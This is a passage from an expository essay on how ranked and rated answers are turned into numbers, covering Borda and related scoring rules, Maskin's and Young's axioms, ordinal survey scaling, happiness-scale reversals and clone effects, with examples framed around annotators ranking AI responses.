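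Average utility is only one possible aim. If the aim is to find the option that gives the highest utility to whoever likes it most, plurality has the best chance of finding it, whatever the distribution of utilities. If we judge each option by the person who likes it least, the best rule is generally negative voting, which gives one point for every place but the last. These two rules pick different responses in the running example, so even someone who knew the distribution would need a view about fairness before choosing the points.

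The running example also gives us reason to doubt the independence assumption. If every value were an independent draw from one distribution, all six orders of A, B and C would be equally likely, and about 17 of 100 annotators would give each. Only two orders occur, and Friedman's test has already ruled out chance as the explanation. The responses more likely differ in ways that all annotators notice, since all of them put B above C. In that case, other people's rankings help predict a person's utilities, and the proof no longer holds.

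With many voters, one might hope that errors in the spacing cancel out. Pivato (2016), in *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules*, works out when they do. He writes the average welfare from option a as

U(a) = (c_1 · u_1(a) + … + c_n · u_n(a)) / n,

where u_i is voter i's utility and c_i is a constant that converts it into common units. Nobody needs to know these constants. They can vary randomly, provided that they are independent, each has an expected value of 1, and their variance stays below a fixed limit. Pivato also assumes that the best option leads every other by at least some fixed amount of average welfare, however many voters there are. If the utilities meet further statistical conditions, a well-chosen scoring rule will then almost certainly pick the best option in a large enough population. A voter's points may misstate that voter's utilities, but independent errors that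 are zero on average disappear in a large sum.

An error that everyone in a group makes does not shrink as the group grows. All the majority annotators in case I put B at 0.1 of the way from C to A, but Borda treats each of them as putting it at 0.5. Adding more annotators of the same kind leaves B the winner. The condition on the constants can also fail, because if the people who prefer B generally have more at stake than those who prefer A, the constants do not all have an expected value of 1. The fixed lead is hard to reconcile with Laplace's model, in which all options approach the same average as the number of voters grows. Pivato relaxes the fixed-lead assumption for some of his results, noting that choosing the second-best option is no catastrophe when it is nearly as good as the best.

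Even where the conditions hold, they do not single out equal steps. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, finds that Borda, approval voting and any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can all come close to the best choice in large populations. In Weber's model with three options, approval voting, which lets each voter mark as many options as they like, does slightly better than Borda. This may be because whether a voter marks their second option gives some indication of whether they value it closer to the first or the last, which a ranking never does.

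### Counting noticeable differences

In 1952, Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz suggested a different unit of value, the smallest difference in preference that a person notices. A person can distinguish only a limited number of levels of preference, and is indifferent between options on the same level. Goodman and Markowitz assumed that a step from one level to the next has the same ethical weight for everyone and everywhere on the scale. Social welfare is then the sum of people's levels.

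A ranking yields these levels only if the options occupy every level from the lowest to the highest. Suppose the utilities in case II are levels, so that a majority annotator has A on level 10, B on level 9 and C on level 0. A ranking of the three shows two steps, but the step from A to B spans one level and the step from B to C spans nine. We could fill in the missing levels by asking about more options, but we would need one on every level that any annotator could distinguish.

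Another objection is that some people discriminate more finely than others. A wine critic may notice thirty levels where a casual drinker notices three, so summing levels would give the critic ten times the influence over the same range of wines. In case II, B leads A by 9.4 levels to 6 on average. If the majority annotators could distinguish ten times as many levels, they would put A on level 100 and B on level 90. A would then win by 60 to 58 on average because its supporters discriminate more finely. Giving everyone the same number of levels would avoid this, but the smallest noticeable difference would no longer be the common unit.

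### Maskin's modified independence condition

Other defences of Borda appeal to how the voting rule behaves and do not estimate anyone's utility. Their background is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about rules that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking. His condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the collective order of two options, x and y, to depend only on how each person ranks x against y. With three or more options, no rule can meet this condition if it also accepts every possible set of rankings, follows unanimous preferences and has no dictator.

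People usually want independence because it prevents spoilers. Maskin gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, in which 40% of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump, and 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio. Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% who rank Rubio first moved him to last place, Kasich would win with 60% of first places, even though no voter had changed their mind about Trump and Kasich.

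Maskin argues that Arrow's condition is stronger than necessary to prevent this, and that it also rules out any use of preference intensity. He compares two further sets of ballots, scenarios 3 and 4. In both, 55% of voters rank y over x over z. The other 45% rank x over z over y in scenario 3 and x over y over z in scenario 4. With 3, 2 and 1 points and 100 voters, the Borda totals are as follows.

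| | The 45% | The 55% | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 3 | x, z, y | y, x, z | 245 | 210 | 145 |
| Scenario 4 | x, y, z | y, x, z | 245 | 255 | 100 |

The winner changes from x to y, even though every voter ranks x against y the same way in both scenarios, so Borda violates Arrow's condition. But z is not a spoiler here, because nobody ranks it first. The 45% no longer put z between x and y, and Maskin takes this as a sign that their preference for x over y is weaker.

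His argument for this assumes exchangeability, which means that an observer who does not yet know what x, y and z are regards a person's three utilities as random, and any assignment of the same three values to the options as equally likely. Suppose the values are 10, 4 and 0. If z lies between x and y, the gap between x and y is 10. If z is below both, the gap is 6, and if z is above both, it is 4. The gap is largest when z is in the middle, whatever the three values are, so the expected gap is also largest then, even if the observer knows nothing else about the distribution.

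Maskin's modified condition lets the rule use this information. The collective order of x and y must stay the same between two sets of rankings only if, in both sets, each person ranks x and y in the same order with the same number of options between them. Scenarios 3 and 4 do not meet the second requirement, so the collective order may change. The Trump and Kasich example does meet it, because no voter ranks Rubio between the other two. Plurality therefore fails the modified condition as well as Arrow's, and instant-runoff voting also fails both.

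His theorem covers rules that accept every possible set of rankings and respond to them continuously. It adds these requirements to the modified condition:

- Anonymity: exchanging rankings between voters makes no difference.
- Neutrality: renaming the options changes nothing except the names in the result.
- Positive responsiveness: if x rises against y on some ballots, x does not fall against y in the collective order, and a tie turns into a lead for x.
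- Ranking consistency: if separate groups of voters all arrive at the same strict collective ranking, the option at the top of it is also at the top for the combined group.

The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies all of them. The proof assumes a continuum of voters, and Maskin leaves open how far the result extends to a finite number of voters.

The simplest part of the proof shows how the equal steps arise. Suppose the voters are split equally among three orders: xyz, yzx and zxy. If the rule put x above y, neutrality and anonymity would force it to put y above z and z above x. That is a cycle, so x and y must tie. Two thirds of the voters have x directly above y, and one third have y two places above x. By the modified condition, x and y must still tie if some of the voters with x directly above y move z from below both options to above both, or the reverse. One voter who ranks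 z between x and y therefore always cancels out two opposing voters who don't. Maskin remarks that no axiom mentions comparisons between people, and that this two-to-one ratio follows from all of them together.

Exchangeability alone would not give this rate. According to Maskin, it only allows us to compare the gap between x and y when z is between them with the gap when z is not. It does not determine whether the gap is larger when z is below both or above both. Exponential draws are exchangeable, but with three options the top gap averages 1 and the bottom gap 1/2. Someone who knew that people's values were exponential would therefore want first place to lead second by more than second leads third. The modified condition rules this out. If a voter moves z from last place to first, x may go from first to second and y from second to third, but there are still no options between them, so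 x's lead over y must count the same as before. Any scoring rule with unequal steps violates this requirement.

Averaging over the two cases comes closer to equal steps. With values of 10, 4 and 0, the gap between x and y is 10 when z is in the middle. Otherwise it is 6 or 4, which average to 5, half as much. This ratio holds for any three values, so someone who knew only how many options lie between x and y would have a good reason to count a lead of two places as double a lead of one. The ratio does not hold in general for longer rankings. With four exponential draws, options two places apart have an average gap 1.91 times that of neighbours. A complete ballot also shows the places themselves, so a rule based only on the number of options in between leaves out part of what the voter reported.

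In the running example, the 40% minority ranks C between B and A, while the 60% majority ranks nothing between A and B. Equal steps therefore count the minority's gap as two and the majority's as one, which favours B by 40 · 2 = 80 to 60 · 1 = 60. In case II, the true gaps are 10 for the minority and 1 for the majority, so B is the better choice. In case I, they are 2 and 9, so A is better, and counting C wrongly makes the minority's gap the larger one.

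### Equal steps from pairwise comparisons

Peyton Young's 1974 characterisation of Borda does not use preference intensity. Its central axiom, consistency, requires that if x is a top choice for each of several separate groups of voters, it is also a top choice for all of them together. Maskin's ranking consistency is much weaker. It applies only if the groups agree on the entire ranking, and almost every standard voting method satisfies it. Young showed in 1975 that consistency, together with anonymity and neutrality, leads to scoring rules. These include plurality, so consistency is a reason for adding up points but not for spacing them equally.

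The equal steps come from cancellation, the condition described earlier that all the options tie if every pair ties. Young's other axioms are neutrality and faithfulness, which means that a lone voter gets their first choice. Suppose two voters submit opposite ballots, x, y, z and z, y, x, and each values their favourite at 1, y at 0.9 and their last choice at 0. Then y has a total utility of 1.8, while x and z have 1 each. Under cancellation the three options still tie, because only the pairwise counts matter. Maskin's condition also gives a tie, but it does so by counting the options in between.

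*Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring, 2018) gives another reason to prefer Borda to other scoring rules. In the paper, one option dominates another if it beats the other by a majority and has a larger majority margin than the other against every remaining option. Borda is the only scoring rule that never selects a dominated option. Suppose voters divide their first places equally among four options, with every order of those four equally common, and all of them put a fifth option second. The fifth option beats each of the others by 75% to 25%, while the others tie among themselves, so it dominates them all. Plurality cannot select it because nobody puts it first.

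*The Borda Method Is Most Likely to Respect the Condorcet Principle* (Van Newenhizen, 1992) also connects equal steps to majorities. If voter profiles are uniformly distributed, no other scoring rule is more likely than Borda to put a Condorcet winner first. Borda can still fail to do so on a particular profile, as in the running example, where A is the Condorcet winner and Borda selects B. Nehring's condition does not decide between A and B, because A has a majority over B but B has the larger margin against C, so neither dominates the other.

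Borda gives every opponent the same weight, but other weights can also meet Nehring's efficiency standard, which extends dominance to lotteries over options. One of his proposals is to weight each opponent by its share of first places, partly because Borda is so sensitive to adding clones or options that nobody would choose. In the running example, the weights would be 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. If we count an option's comparison with itself as a half, A scores 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.54 and B scores 0.6 · 0.4 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.44. A now wins because B's unanimous victory over C no longer counts.

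## Ordinal answers as numbers in psychometrics and happiness research

Researchers turn survey answers into numbers much as scoring rules turn ranks into points. A questionnaire might ask whether people strongly disagree, disagree, feel neutral, agree or strongly agree with a statement. These answers have an order, but the order does not determine how far "agree" is from "neutral". Psychologists and economists have argued for decades about whether to average such answers, and some have tried to measure the distances instead of assuming them.

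### Likert scores and football numbers

In 1932, the psychologist Rensis Likert proposed scoring the five answers from 1 to 5 and adding up the scores over several statements on the same topic. He had also tried a more laborious method, which derived each answer's score from a normal distribution, and the two sets of totals correlated at 0.99. The simple scores were good enough to put people in order, but they still assume a spacing between the answers. Someone who answers 1 to one statement and 5 to another gets the same total as someone who answers 3 to both, which assumes that strong agreement is as far above neutral as strong disagreement is below it.

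By Stevens's classification of scales, averages of such ordinal answers are not strictly meaningful. Frederic Lord replied in 1953 with a story in which a professor sells football shirt numbers to university players from a machine. The first-year team complains that its numbers are too low and suspects that someone has tampered with the machine. Shirt numbers only identify players, so by Stevens's rules nobody should average them. A statistician averages them anyway and shows that random draws from the machine would almost never produce a mean as low as the first-year team's.

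Lord was right about that question. The first-years were complaining about the numbers themselves, and the chance distribution of a mean does not depend on what the numbers measure. Rank-sum tests are valid for the same reason. But psychologists usually average answers to find out which group has the stronger attitude, and the result can depend on the spacing between the numbers assigned to the answers.

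### Distances from confusion

Louis Thurstone's method of 1927 estimates the spacing from how often people confuse two items. Thurstone assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it, and that these impressions follow a normal distribution around the item's scale value μ. If the impressions are independent and have the same standard deviation σ for every item, the share of comparisons in which item i beats item j is

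P(i over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The inverse of Φ turns shares into distances. Suppose that judges call crime i more serious than crime j 84% of the time, and j more serious than k 69% of the time. The distances are about 1 and 0.5, in units of σ√2, so the first gap is twice the second. The model also makes a prediction that we can check: i should lead k by 1.5 units, and so win 93% of the time.

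The accuracy of these distances depends on the assumptions about noise. If the impression of i varies more than that of the other crimes, i needs a larger gap to win 84% of the time, and the method understates that gap. The shape of the distribution also matters, especially for lopsided comparisons. A 99.9% win rate corresponds to a gap 3.1 times as large as the gap for an 84% win rate under the normal curve, and 4.2 times as large under the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model.

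Thurstone's check fails in the running example. A beats both B and C with 60% of the annotators, which would put B and C equally far below A, but every annotator ranks B above C. No set of scale values fits all three results, because the disagreement comes from two groups with different preferences rather than from individual annotators wavering.

### Estimating the cut-points

Ordered probit applies the same normal distribution to ratings. It assumes that each person has an unobserved attitude h, and that the answer depends on which of several cut-points h lies between. With three answers, people give the lowest if h is below the first cut-point, the highest if h is above the second, and otherwise the middle one. Since h has no natural zero or unit, we can set these two cut-points at 0 and 1. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of a group then follow from

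share of lowest answers = Φ(−μ/σ), share of highest answers = 1 − Φ((1 − μ)/σ).

With five answers there are two more cut-points, which the model estimates from the data without requiring even spacing.

In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2018) apply the model to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered families in poor neighbourhoods vouchers for housing in areas with less poverty. Years later, researchers asked the participants how happy they were.

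| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved with a voucher | 17.4% | 56.4% | 26.2% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Comparable families without one | 28.8% | 47.0% | 24.2% | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The movers have the higher mean and the smaller spread.

Most psychologists don't estimate cut-points. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) surveyed articles in leading psychology journals. According to *Ordinal Models*, all 68 articles that analysed ordinal data used metric models, which are methods such as the t-test that treat the labels as quantities. Liddell and Kruschke showed that these methods can find differences that don't exist, miss ones that do, and get the direction of a difference wrong.

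An ordered probit calculation shows how all three errors arise. It uses a five-point scale with cut-points at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Attitudes in group P have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives an average rating of 3.93. Attitudes in group Q have a standard deviation of 2, and their mean varies across the table.

| True mean of Q (P is 4) | Average rating of Q (P is 3.93) | Error |
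|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 3.67 | A difference appears where there is none |
| 4.30 | 3.85 | Q seems to have the lower mean |
| 4.43 | 3.93 | A real difference disappears |

The highest answer covers every attitude above 4.5, so someone at 5 and someone at 8 both count as 5. Q has more people far above the top cut-point, and their ratings understate their attitudes. The cut-points in this example are evenly spaced, so even spacing alone does not prevent the errors.

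A blog post announcing *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* gives an example from real ratings of two films. The metric model ranks one film higher, while ordered probit ranks the other higher and fits the ratings much better. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) recommend ordinal regression models as a practical solution and provide a tutorial. AI developers who have annotators grade responses on a scale also have to choose between metric and ordinal models.

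But ordered probit replaces one assumption about spacing with another. Its means are averages on a scale that makes attitudes normally distributed within each group. If we stretch the top of that scale, the order of people's attitudes stays the same and the model fits the answers equally well, but the averages change. When two groups have different spreads, as P and Q do, enough stretching can reverse which group has the higher average.

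### Orderings of combinations

In some cases, an ordering alone does fix the spacing. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey proved this in 1964 for orderings of combinations, in a theory known as conjoint measurement. Suppose that someone compares jobs that differ in salary and holiday, and is indifferent within each of these pairs:

- 30,000 dollars with 25 days, or 35,000 with 20 days
- 35,000 dollars with 25 days, or 42,000 with 20 days

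The raise from 30,000 to 35,000 makes up for the loss of five days' holiday, and so does the raise from 35,000 to 42,000. If the value of a job is the sum of the values of its salary and its holiday, the two raises are worth the same to this person. We could continue in this way to mark off equal steps in the value of salary, without asking how much better one job is than another.

The theorem says when the values of two factors do add up. The order of salaries must not depend on the amount of holiday, or the other way round. The orderings must also satisfy a condition called double cancellation. Write (a, x) for a job with salary a and holiday x. If (a, x) is at least as good as (b, y), and (b, z) is at least as good as (c, x), then (a, z) must be at least as good as (c, y). Additive values imply this, since adding the two inequalities

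f(a) + g(x) ≥ f(b) + g(y) and f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x)

cancels f(b) and g(x). Two further conditions concern the range of options. It must be possible to offset a change in one factor by a change in the other, and a finite number of equal steps must be enough to cover any gap. If all the conditions hold, functions f and g exist whose sum puts the combinations in the right order, and they are unique up to a change of zero and unit. They are therefore interval scales.

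This result depends on choosing to combine the values by adding them. If we replace each value by its exponential and multiply instead, the combinations stay in the same order but the gaps change. The expected-utility scale of von Neumann and Morgenstern is likewise unique only among scales that rank gambles by their expected value. Conjoint measurement also needs a second factor to trade against, such as holiday in this example or money in willingness-to-pay studies, and a ranking of A, B and C has no such factor.

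### When relabelling reverses an average

Economists were slower than psychologists to use such scales. *The comparability of subjective scales* recounts that they effectively gave up measuring feelings in the decades after Lionel Robbins's criticisms of 1932, and returned to it from the 1970s. Researchers now routinely use the numbers printed on the questionnaire to compare the average happiness of countries or regress life satisfaction on income.

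Suppose everyone in group X gives the middle answer on a three-point scale, while in group Y 45% give the lowest answer and 55% the highest. If the answers are labelled 1, 2 and 3, Y has the higher average, 2.1 to 2, but if they are labelled 0, 9 and 10, X does, 9 to 5.5. Both sets of labels preserve the order of the answers. If the lowest answer is worth 0 and the highest 1, the averages are equal when the middle answer is worth 0.55.

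To see when this can happen, we can write an average in terms of the gaps between labels. With labels l_1 to l_K,

average = l_1 + (l_2 − l_1) · S_1 + … + (l_K − l_(K−1)) · S_(K−1),

where S_k is the share of people who answer above category k. The labels affect only the gaps, which must be positive. If one group has at least as large a share as the other above every category, and a larger one above some category, it has the higher average under any labels. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. If each group has the larger share above some category, we can always reverse the order by making the right gap wide enough. In the example, X has the larger share above the lowest answer, 100% to 55%, and Y has the larger share above the middle one, 55% to 0%.

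We can use the same condition to find which results in the running example depend on the choice of points. The table shows how often each response comes first, and how often it comes first or second.

| | First | First or second |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 100% |
| C | 0% | 40% |

A and B both dominate C, so no scoring rule that gives every higher place more points can put C above either. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so their order depends on the points for second place.

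Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, extend the condition to regressions. Their method uses a separate regression for each category to predict whether a person answers above it. Some relabelling can reverse the estimated effect of a variable such as income on average happiness if and only if the variable's coefficient differs in sign between these regressions.

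One of their examples is the Easterlin paradox, the finding that growth in national income does not make people happier on average over time. In American data from 1973 to 2006, the share of people who were "very happy" fell as income per head rose, but so did the share who were "not too happy". If the steps between answers are equal, the estimated effect of income on average happiness is slightly negative. It becomes positive if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". That ratio is not outlandish, but even if the top two answers are given the same number, the positive effect is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so changing the numbers cannot produce good evidence that growth makes people happier.

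Comparing medians avoids the problem, since finding a median requires only that the answers be ordered. In the first example, Y's median answer is the highest and X's is the middle one. But Y's median would be the same if the 45% at the bottom moved up to the middle, so a policymaker who cares about those people needs more than the median.

### Bond and Lang's reversals

Bond and Lang (2019) make the best-known challenge to happiness research in *The sad truth about happiness scales*. Beyond the problem of relabelling, they point out that people who give the same answer need not be equally happy. The "very happy" people in one group may be much happier than those in another, and a three-point scale would not show the difference. Dominance guarantees which group has the higher average only if we assume that each answer corresponds to the same average happiness in both groups. Without such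 an assumption, the conditions for ranking two groups are so strict that real data are unlikely ever to meet them.

Researchers usually get around this by assuming that happiness is normally distributed, as in ordered probit. Bond and Lang then replace h by exp(ch), with c above 0, which keeps everybody in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. If h is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is

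exp(cμ + c²σ²/2).

A larger spread now raises the average. If group 1 has the higher mean and group 2 the larger spread, the two are level at

c = 2(μ_1 − μ_2) / (σ_2² − σ_1²),

and group 2 leads for any larger c. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger spread, a mirror-image transformation that stretches the bottom of the scale reverses the order instead. Only exactly equal spreads would rule out both, and Bond and Lang rejected equal spreads wherever they had the data to test for them.

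They re-analysed nine prominent findings. They judge how strong a stretch is by comparing the resulting distribution of happiness with the distributions of American income and wealth, which have long upper tails. The last column of the table shows the c required for each reversal divided by the c that would make happiness as skewed as income. The same ratio for wealth is 1.3.

| Finding if happiness is normal | Part of the scale to stretch | Stretch needed (income = 1) |
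|---|---|---|
| Average happiness falls as US income per head grows | Bottom | 0.3 |
| Married men are happier than single men | Top | 0.6 |
| Moving to a low-poverty area raises happiness | Top | 0.8 |
| Married women with children are less happy than those without | Bottom | 1.3 |
| Married men with children are less happy than those without | Bottom | 1.4 |
| US women's happiness has fallen relative to men's | Bottom | 2.2 |
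| Disability lowers happiness | Top | 2.8 |
| Married women are happier than single women | Bottom | 5.3 |

Some of these reversals are more worrying than others. A small change in the assumed scale is enough to make single men happier on average than married men. The result for women holds unless happiness is far more skewed than wealth, and Bond and Lang find it easy to believe that disability lowers average happiness under a broad range of scales.

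The remaining three findings concern countries, age, and the effects of unemployment and inflation. Nigeria is the happiest of 59 countries if we stretch the top of the scale until happiness in the average country is as skewed as American wealth, and the least happy if we stretch the bottom equally far. In Denmark, happiness over the life cycle is roughly U-shaped if it is normally distributed, but rises or falls steadily with age if the distribution is skewed. In European data, a one-point rise in unemployment lowers average life satisfaction as much as a 1.73-point rise in inflation if happiness is normally distributed. A modest stretch at the top of the scale lowers that figure to 1, and an equal stretch at the bottom raises it to 2.06. A government that used these estimates to weigh unemployment against inflation would therefore need to know the shape of the scale.

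Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups use the same cut-points, and rejected that hypothesis in every case where the data allowed a test. For example, disabled people seem to have lower thresholds for reporting high satisfaction, so comparing their answers with other people's may understate the effect of disability. The tests assume that happiness is normally distributed, or becomes so under the exponential stretch. Different cut-points would make it hard to compare people even if the steps on everyone's scale were equal.

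### How extreme the relabelling must be

Kaiser and Vendrik object that many of these reversals rely on differences that nobody has observed. Moving to Opportunity is a clear case. Among the families who moved, 82.6% answered above "not too happy", compared with 71.2% of the other families, and 26.2% answered "very happy", compared with 24.2%. No relabelling of the three answers can therefore reverse the result. Bond and Lang's reversal comes from within the top category. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so the group with the larger spread has more extremely happy people, and they have a large effect on the average once we stretch the scale. Bond and Lang suggest that some families may have been extremely happy in their old neighbourhoods and unable to replace what they lost. This is possible, but a survey with three answers provides no evidence of it.

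Finer scales provide some evidence about differences within categories. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) measured life satisfaction on both a continuous scale and a categorical one, and the two gave nearly identical regression coefficients. If groups differed greatly within categories, the continuous scale should have revealed it. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer propose using response times, since people tend to answer faster when their feelings are further from a cut-point.

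Kaiser and Vendrik also argue that the transformations become implausible on longer scales. If we replace each label r on a scale from 0 to 10 with exp(r), the step from 9 to 10 is over 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. Most of the relevant reversals in their analysis of a large German survey needed an even stronger transformation. They concluded that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the variables of interest.

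Kaiser and Lepinteur measure how far a set of labels departs from equal steps. They rescale the gaps between neighbouring labels so that they add up to 1, take their standard deviation, and divide it by the largest value it could have. The result, C, is 0 for equal steps and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. The exponential labels above have a C of about 0.63.

They also derive the smallest C that can reverse a result. Let d_k be the effect of a variable on the share of people who answer above category k, and write d̄ for the mean of these effects and s for their standard deviation. With K categories,

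smallest C = |d̄| / (s · √(K − 2)),

provided that the solution leaves every gap positive. A reversal is harder if the average effect is large, and easier if the effect varies a lot along the scale. For groups X and Y, the differences in shares are −0.45 and 0.55, so d̄ is 0.05, s is 0.5 and the smallest C is 0.10. The Easterlin example needs a C of 0.36.

### Direct tests of equal steps

In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain how they had used a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10. Respondents moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had meant the numbers to be. The sliders started in random positions to avoid suggesting equal steps. Among those who passed the attention and comprehension checks, C averaged 0.17. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, roughly another third had a C below 0.2, and very few were above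 0.5.

These figures rule out exactly equal steps on average, but they may overstate how uneven the steps are. If 36% of respondents have a C of 0, the others must average about 0.27, close to the 0.3 that randomly placed sliders give. Kaiser and Lepinteur correct for people who did not move the sliders far enough, but some of the remaining unevenness may come from the difficulty of the task. People also departed from equal steps in different ways, so their errors should partly cancel in a group average.

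Three other methods gave broadly similar results. In one, researchers told a random half of respondents to treat the steps as equal, and comparing their answers with the other half's gave a C of 0.12. Asking respondents in a separate British survey directly about the size of each gap also gave 0.12. In the third method, which goes back to Andrew Oswald, people rate their own height or weight from 0 to 10 and then state it in ordinary units. This gave a C of about 0.14 for height and between 0.17 and 0.24 for weight. We can check height ratings against a real scale, but we have to assume that people rate their satisfaction in the same way.

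People's later behavior provides another kind of evidence. Kaiser and Oswald found in 2022 that people who are less satisfied with areas of life such as jobs and housing are more likely to leave them later, and that the relationship is close to a straight line. Each step down the scale therefore goes with a similar rise in the chance of leaving. This shows that the numbers contain real information about feelings, but it supports treating the steps as equal only if the chance of leaving is proportional to dissatisfaction. It might not be, since someone might put up with a bad job until it becomes intolerable.

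### How often published results survive

To test how much published research depends on equal steps, Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, with 28,522 regression coefficients. For about 60% of the coefficients, some relabelling could reverse the sign. If C is capped at the observed average of 0.15 to 0.20, the share falls to about 25%.

Even the 25% figure overstates how fragile the research is. Over 80% of these coefficients belong to control variables that the papers did not print, and many are so close to zero that their sign means little. Plausible relabellings reverse almost none of the estimates that the papers discuss and that are significant at the 5% level. The calculation is also a worst case, because it uses the pattern of gaps most damaging to each coefficient. A sign would reverse only if people's scales were uneven by the right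 amount and in the right places.

Statistical significance is less secure. About 85% of these estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lose significance at the 5% level under some relabelling with a C of 0.15 to 0.20, while 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 stay significant under every possible relabelling. Other rating scales in economics have similar problems. In papers from the top five journals, some relabelling could reverse the sign of 58% of the coefficients for trust, 56% for attitudes to risk and 44% for political preferences, compared with 41% for wellbeing.

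The spacing between answers matters most when researchers compare the sizes of effects. Economists sometimes estimate how much money would make up for losing a job by dividing the effect of unemployment on life satisfaction by the effect of income. Kaiser and Lepinteur do this with 1.2 million American survey responses. If the steps between answers are equal, someone with the median income of 54,000 dollars would need about 226,000 dollars a year in compensation. If a C of 0.20 is allowed, the estimate ranges from 186,000 to 312,000 dollars. Unemployment lowers life satisfaction under every relabelling in these data, but the amount of compensation is very sensitive to the spacing.

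The evidence on scale use comes mostly from scales with eleven answer options. Kaiser and Vendrik note that people seem to depart further from equal steps when a scale has only three, so a C of 0.20 may be too strict a limit for the Easterlin example.

We learn even less from it about rankings. A majority annotator in case II could rate the three responses 10, 9 and 0, but a ranking cannot show those gaps. People can therefore use a rating scale in equal steps even when the options they rank are very unevenly spaced.

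## What happens when options are added, removed or duplicated

An option's Borda score counts the options ranked below it, so it depends on which options people rank. In the running example, B wins with an average win rate of 0.7, against 0.6 for A. If we remove C and everyone's preferences stay the same, only the comparison of A with B remains, and A wins it by 60 to 40. Whether C is included therefore determines the winner, even though everyone prefers B to C.

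Duplicating an option also affects the result. The table shows how often A and B beat each possible opponent, counting a comparison between identical options as half a win.

| Opponent | A's win rate | B's win rate | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, or a copy of A | 0.5 | 0.4 | A by 0.1 |
| B, or a copy of B | 0.6 | 0.5 | A by 0.1 |
| C, or a copy of C | 0.6 | 1.0 | B by 0.4 |

B's lead against one C offsets A's lead against four options other than C. B therefore has the higher Borda score if C and its copies make up more than a fifth of the menu, and A does if they make up less. C is a third of the original menu, so B wins. If the menu has four copies of A, C is only a sixth of it, and A wins with an average win rate of 0.54 against 0.52 for B.

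With only two options, every scoring rule that gives first place more points than second is the same as majority voting. Any such rule that picks B from all three options must therefore switch to A when C is removed. Plurality and the Dowdall rule pick A with or without C, but they give inconsistent results on other ballots.

### Fishburn's reversal

Removing a losing option can even reverse the order of all the others. Peter Fishburn, who studied such paradoxes in the 1970s, gave an example with seven voters in which removing x has this effect. Three voters rank the options c, b, a, x; two rank them b, a, x, c; and two rank them a, x, c, b.

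| Option | Points with x | Ballots that rank it above x | Points without x |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| b | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| c | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| x | 6 | | |

When x is removed, each remaining option loses one point for every ballot that ranked it above x. Option a loses the most because all seven voters prefer it to x, and without those seven points it falls from first place to last.

Majorities prefer c to b by 5 to 2, b to a by 5 to 2, and a to c by 4 to 3. These preferences form a cycle, so they don't settle which order is right. Fishburn's computer simulations suggested that the most extreme paradoxes of this kind would almost never occur in practice, but the simulations did not include people who choose which options are offered to influence the result.

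### Independence of clones

In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed a condition to stop duplicates from affecting elections. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) states it for a pair of clones, meaning two options that every voter ranks next to each other. If we remove one clone, the same other options must win as before, and the remaining clone must win if and only if at least one of the two won before.

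B and C are clones by this definition because the majority ranks them second and third, and the minority ranks them first and second. Since A wins without C, independence of clones requires A to win with C. The Borda count picks B instead, which violates the condition.

Under plurality, clones hurt each other instead. Suppose the menu has two copies of A, and half of the majority ranks each copy first. Each copy gets 30% of first places, so B wins with 40%. Instant-runoff voting avoids both problems here. It repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and moves those ballots to their next choice. C is eliminated first, then one copy of A, and the other copy beats B by 60 to 40. Instant-runoff voting satisfies Tideman's condition in general, as do ranked pairs and Schulze's method, which are both based on majority margins.

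However, clones need not be equally good. In case II, the majority values B at 9 and C at 0, and the minority values them at 10 and 1. Everyone ranks B and C next to each other only because no option on the menu falls between them. A rule that satisfies independence of clones would ignore C and choose A, whose average utility is 3.4 points lower than B's. In case I, both groups value B and C one point apart, and ignoring C leads to the better choice. Requiring independence of clones therefore also means making an assumption about spacing, namely that options ranked next to each other on every ballot are close enough in value that one of them can be ignored.

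The assumption that adjacent options are similar is safer when voters rank many options. Delemazure proves that the average share of voters who rank another option between a pair is (m − 2)/m, where m is the number of options. With three options, a pair is adjacent on two thirds of the ballots on average, so adjacency is weak evidence of similarity. With 100 options, a pair is adjacent on only 2% of ballots on average, so two options that every voter ranks next to each other are very likely to have something in common.

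In a large group, voters rarely all rank the same two options next to each other, so Delemazure also studies approximate clones. Their closeness can be measured by the share of voters who rank another option between the two, or by the average number of options ranked between them. With four or more options, instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and Schulze's method can all fail the condition for approximate clones, no matter how close to perfect the clones are. In data from Scottish local elections, figure-skating judges and small deliberating groups, however, removing one of the two options changed the winner less often when the pair was closer to being perfect clones, especially under the methods that satisfy Tideman's condition.

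### Adding candidates to win

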